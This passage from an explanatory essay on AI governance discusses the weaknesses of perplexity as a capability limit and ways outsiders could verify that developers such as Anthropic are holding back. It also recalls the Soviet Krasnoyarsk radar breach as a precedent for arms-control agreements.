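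Other faults are harder to fix. After pretraining, developers now train models to use tools and finish long tasks, which can make an agent much more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. A company close to a limit could put its effort into this later training. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than people did, so by this measure AI passed us years ago.

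OpenAI has also decided to publish its perplexity over time, even though rivals could learn from it. Shared limits require some openness of this kind. But if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, telling rivals how close they are may make them hurry unless the limits bind everyone.

### Signs that restraint is holding

Anthropic's delay will face its first test in January. It would be more convincing if the company told its outside evaluators beforehand what it had to achieve, and they later confirmed that it had waited until it succeeded. It would be most convincing if a rival had released a better model in the meantime. If Anthropic started on schedule without explaining what had changed, or shortened its 14-day wait as soon as it fell behind, the critics would have a strong case.

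Evaluators could also publish how much computing power each company uses to make models more capable and how much for safety. If companies are really pacing themselves, METR's estimate for Anthropic should fall from 1.9 even while the company buys more chips. Outsiders would need similar estimates for OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese developers, because one company's slowdown means little if its customers and staff move to another.

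A law would show that it can restrain developers if a regulator used it to block a model that was ready to earn money and the developer obeyed. For states, the best evidence of restraint would be an agreement that survived the discovery of a breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the Soviet-American treaty on missile defence. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to pull the station down. America stayed in the treaty throughout. America and China have no agreement on AI under which either could be found in breach.
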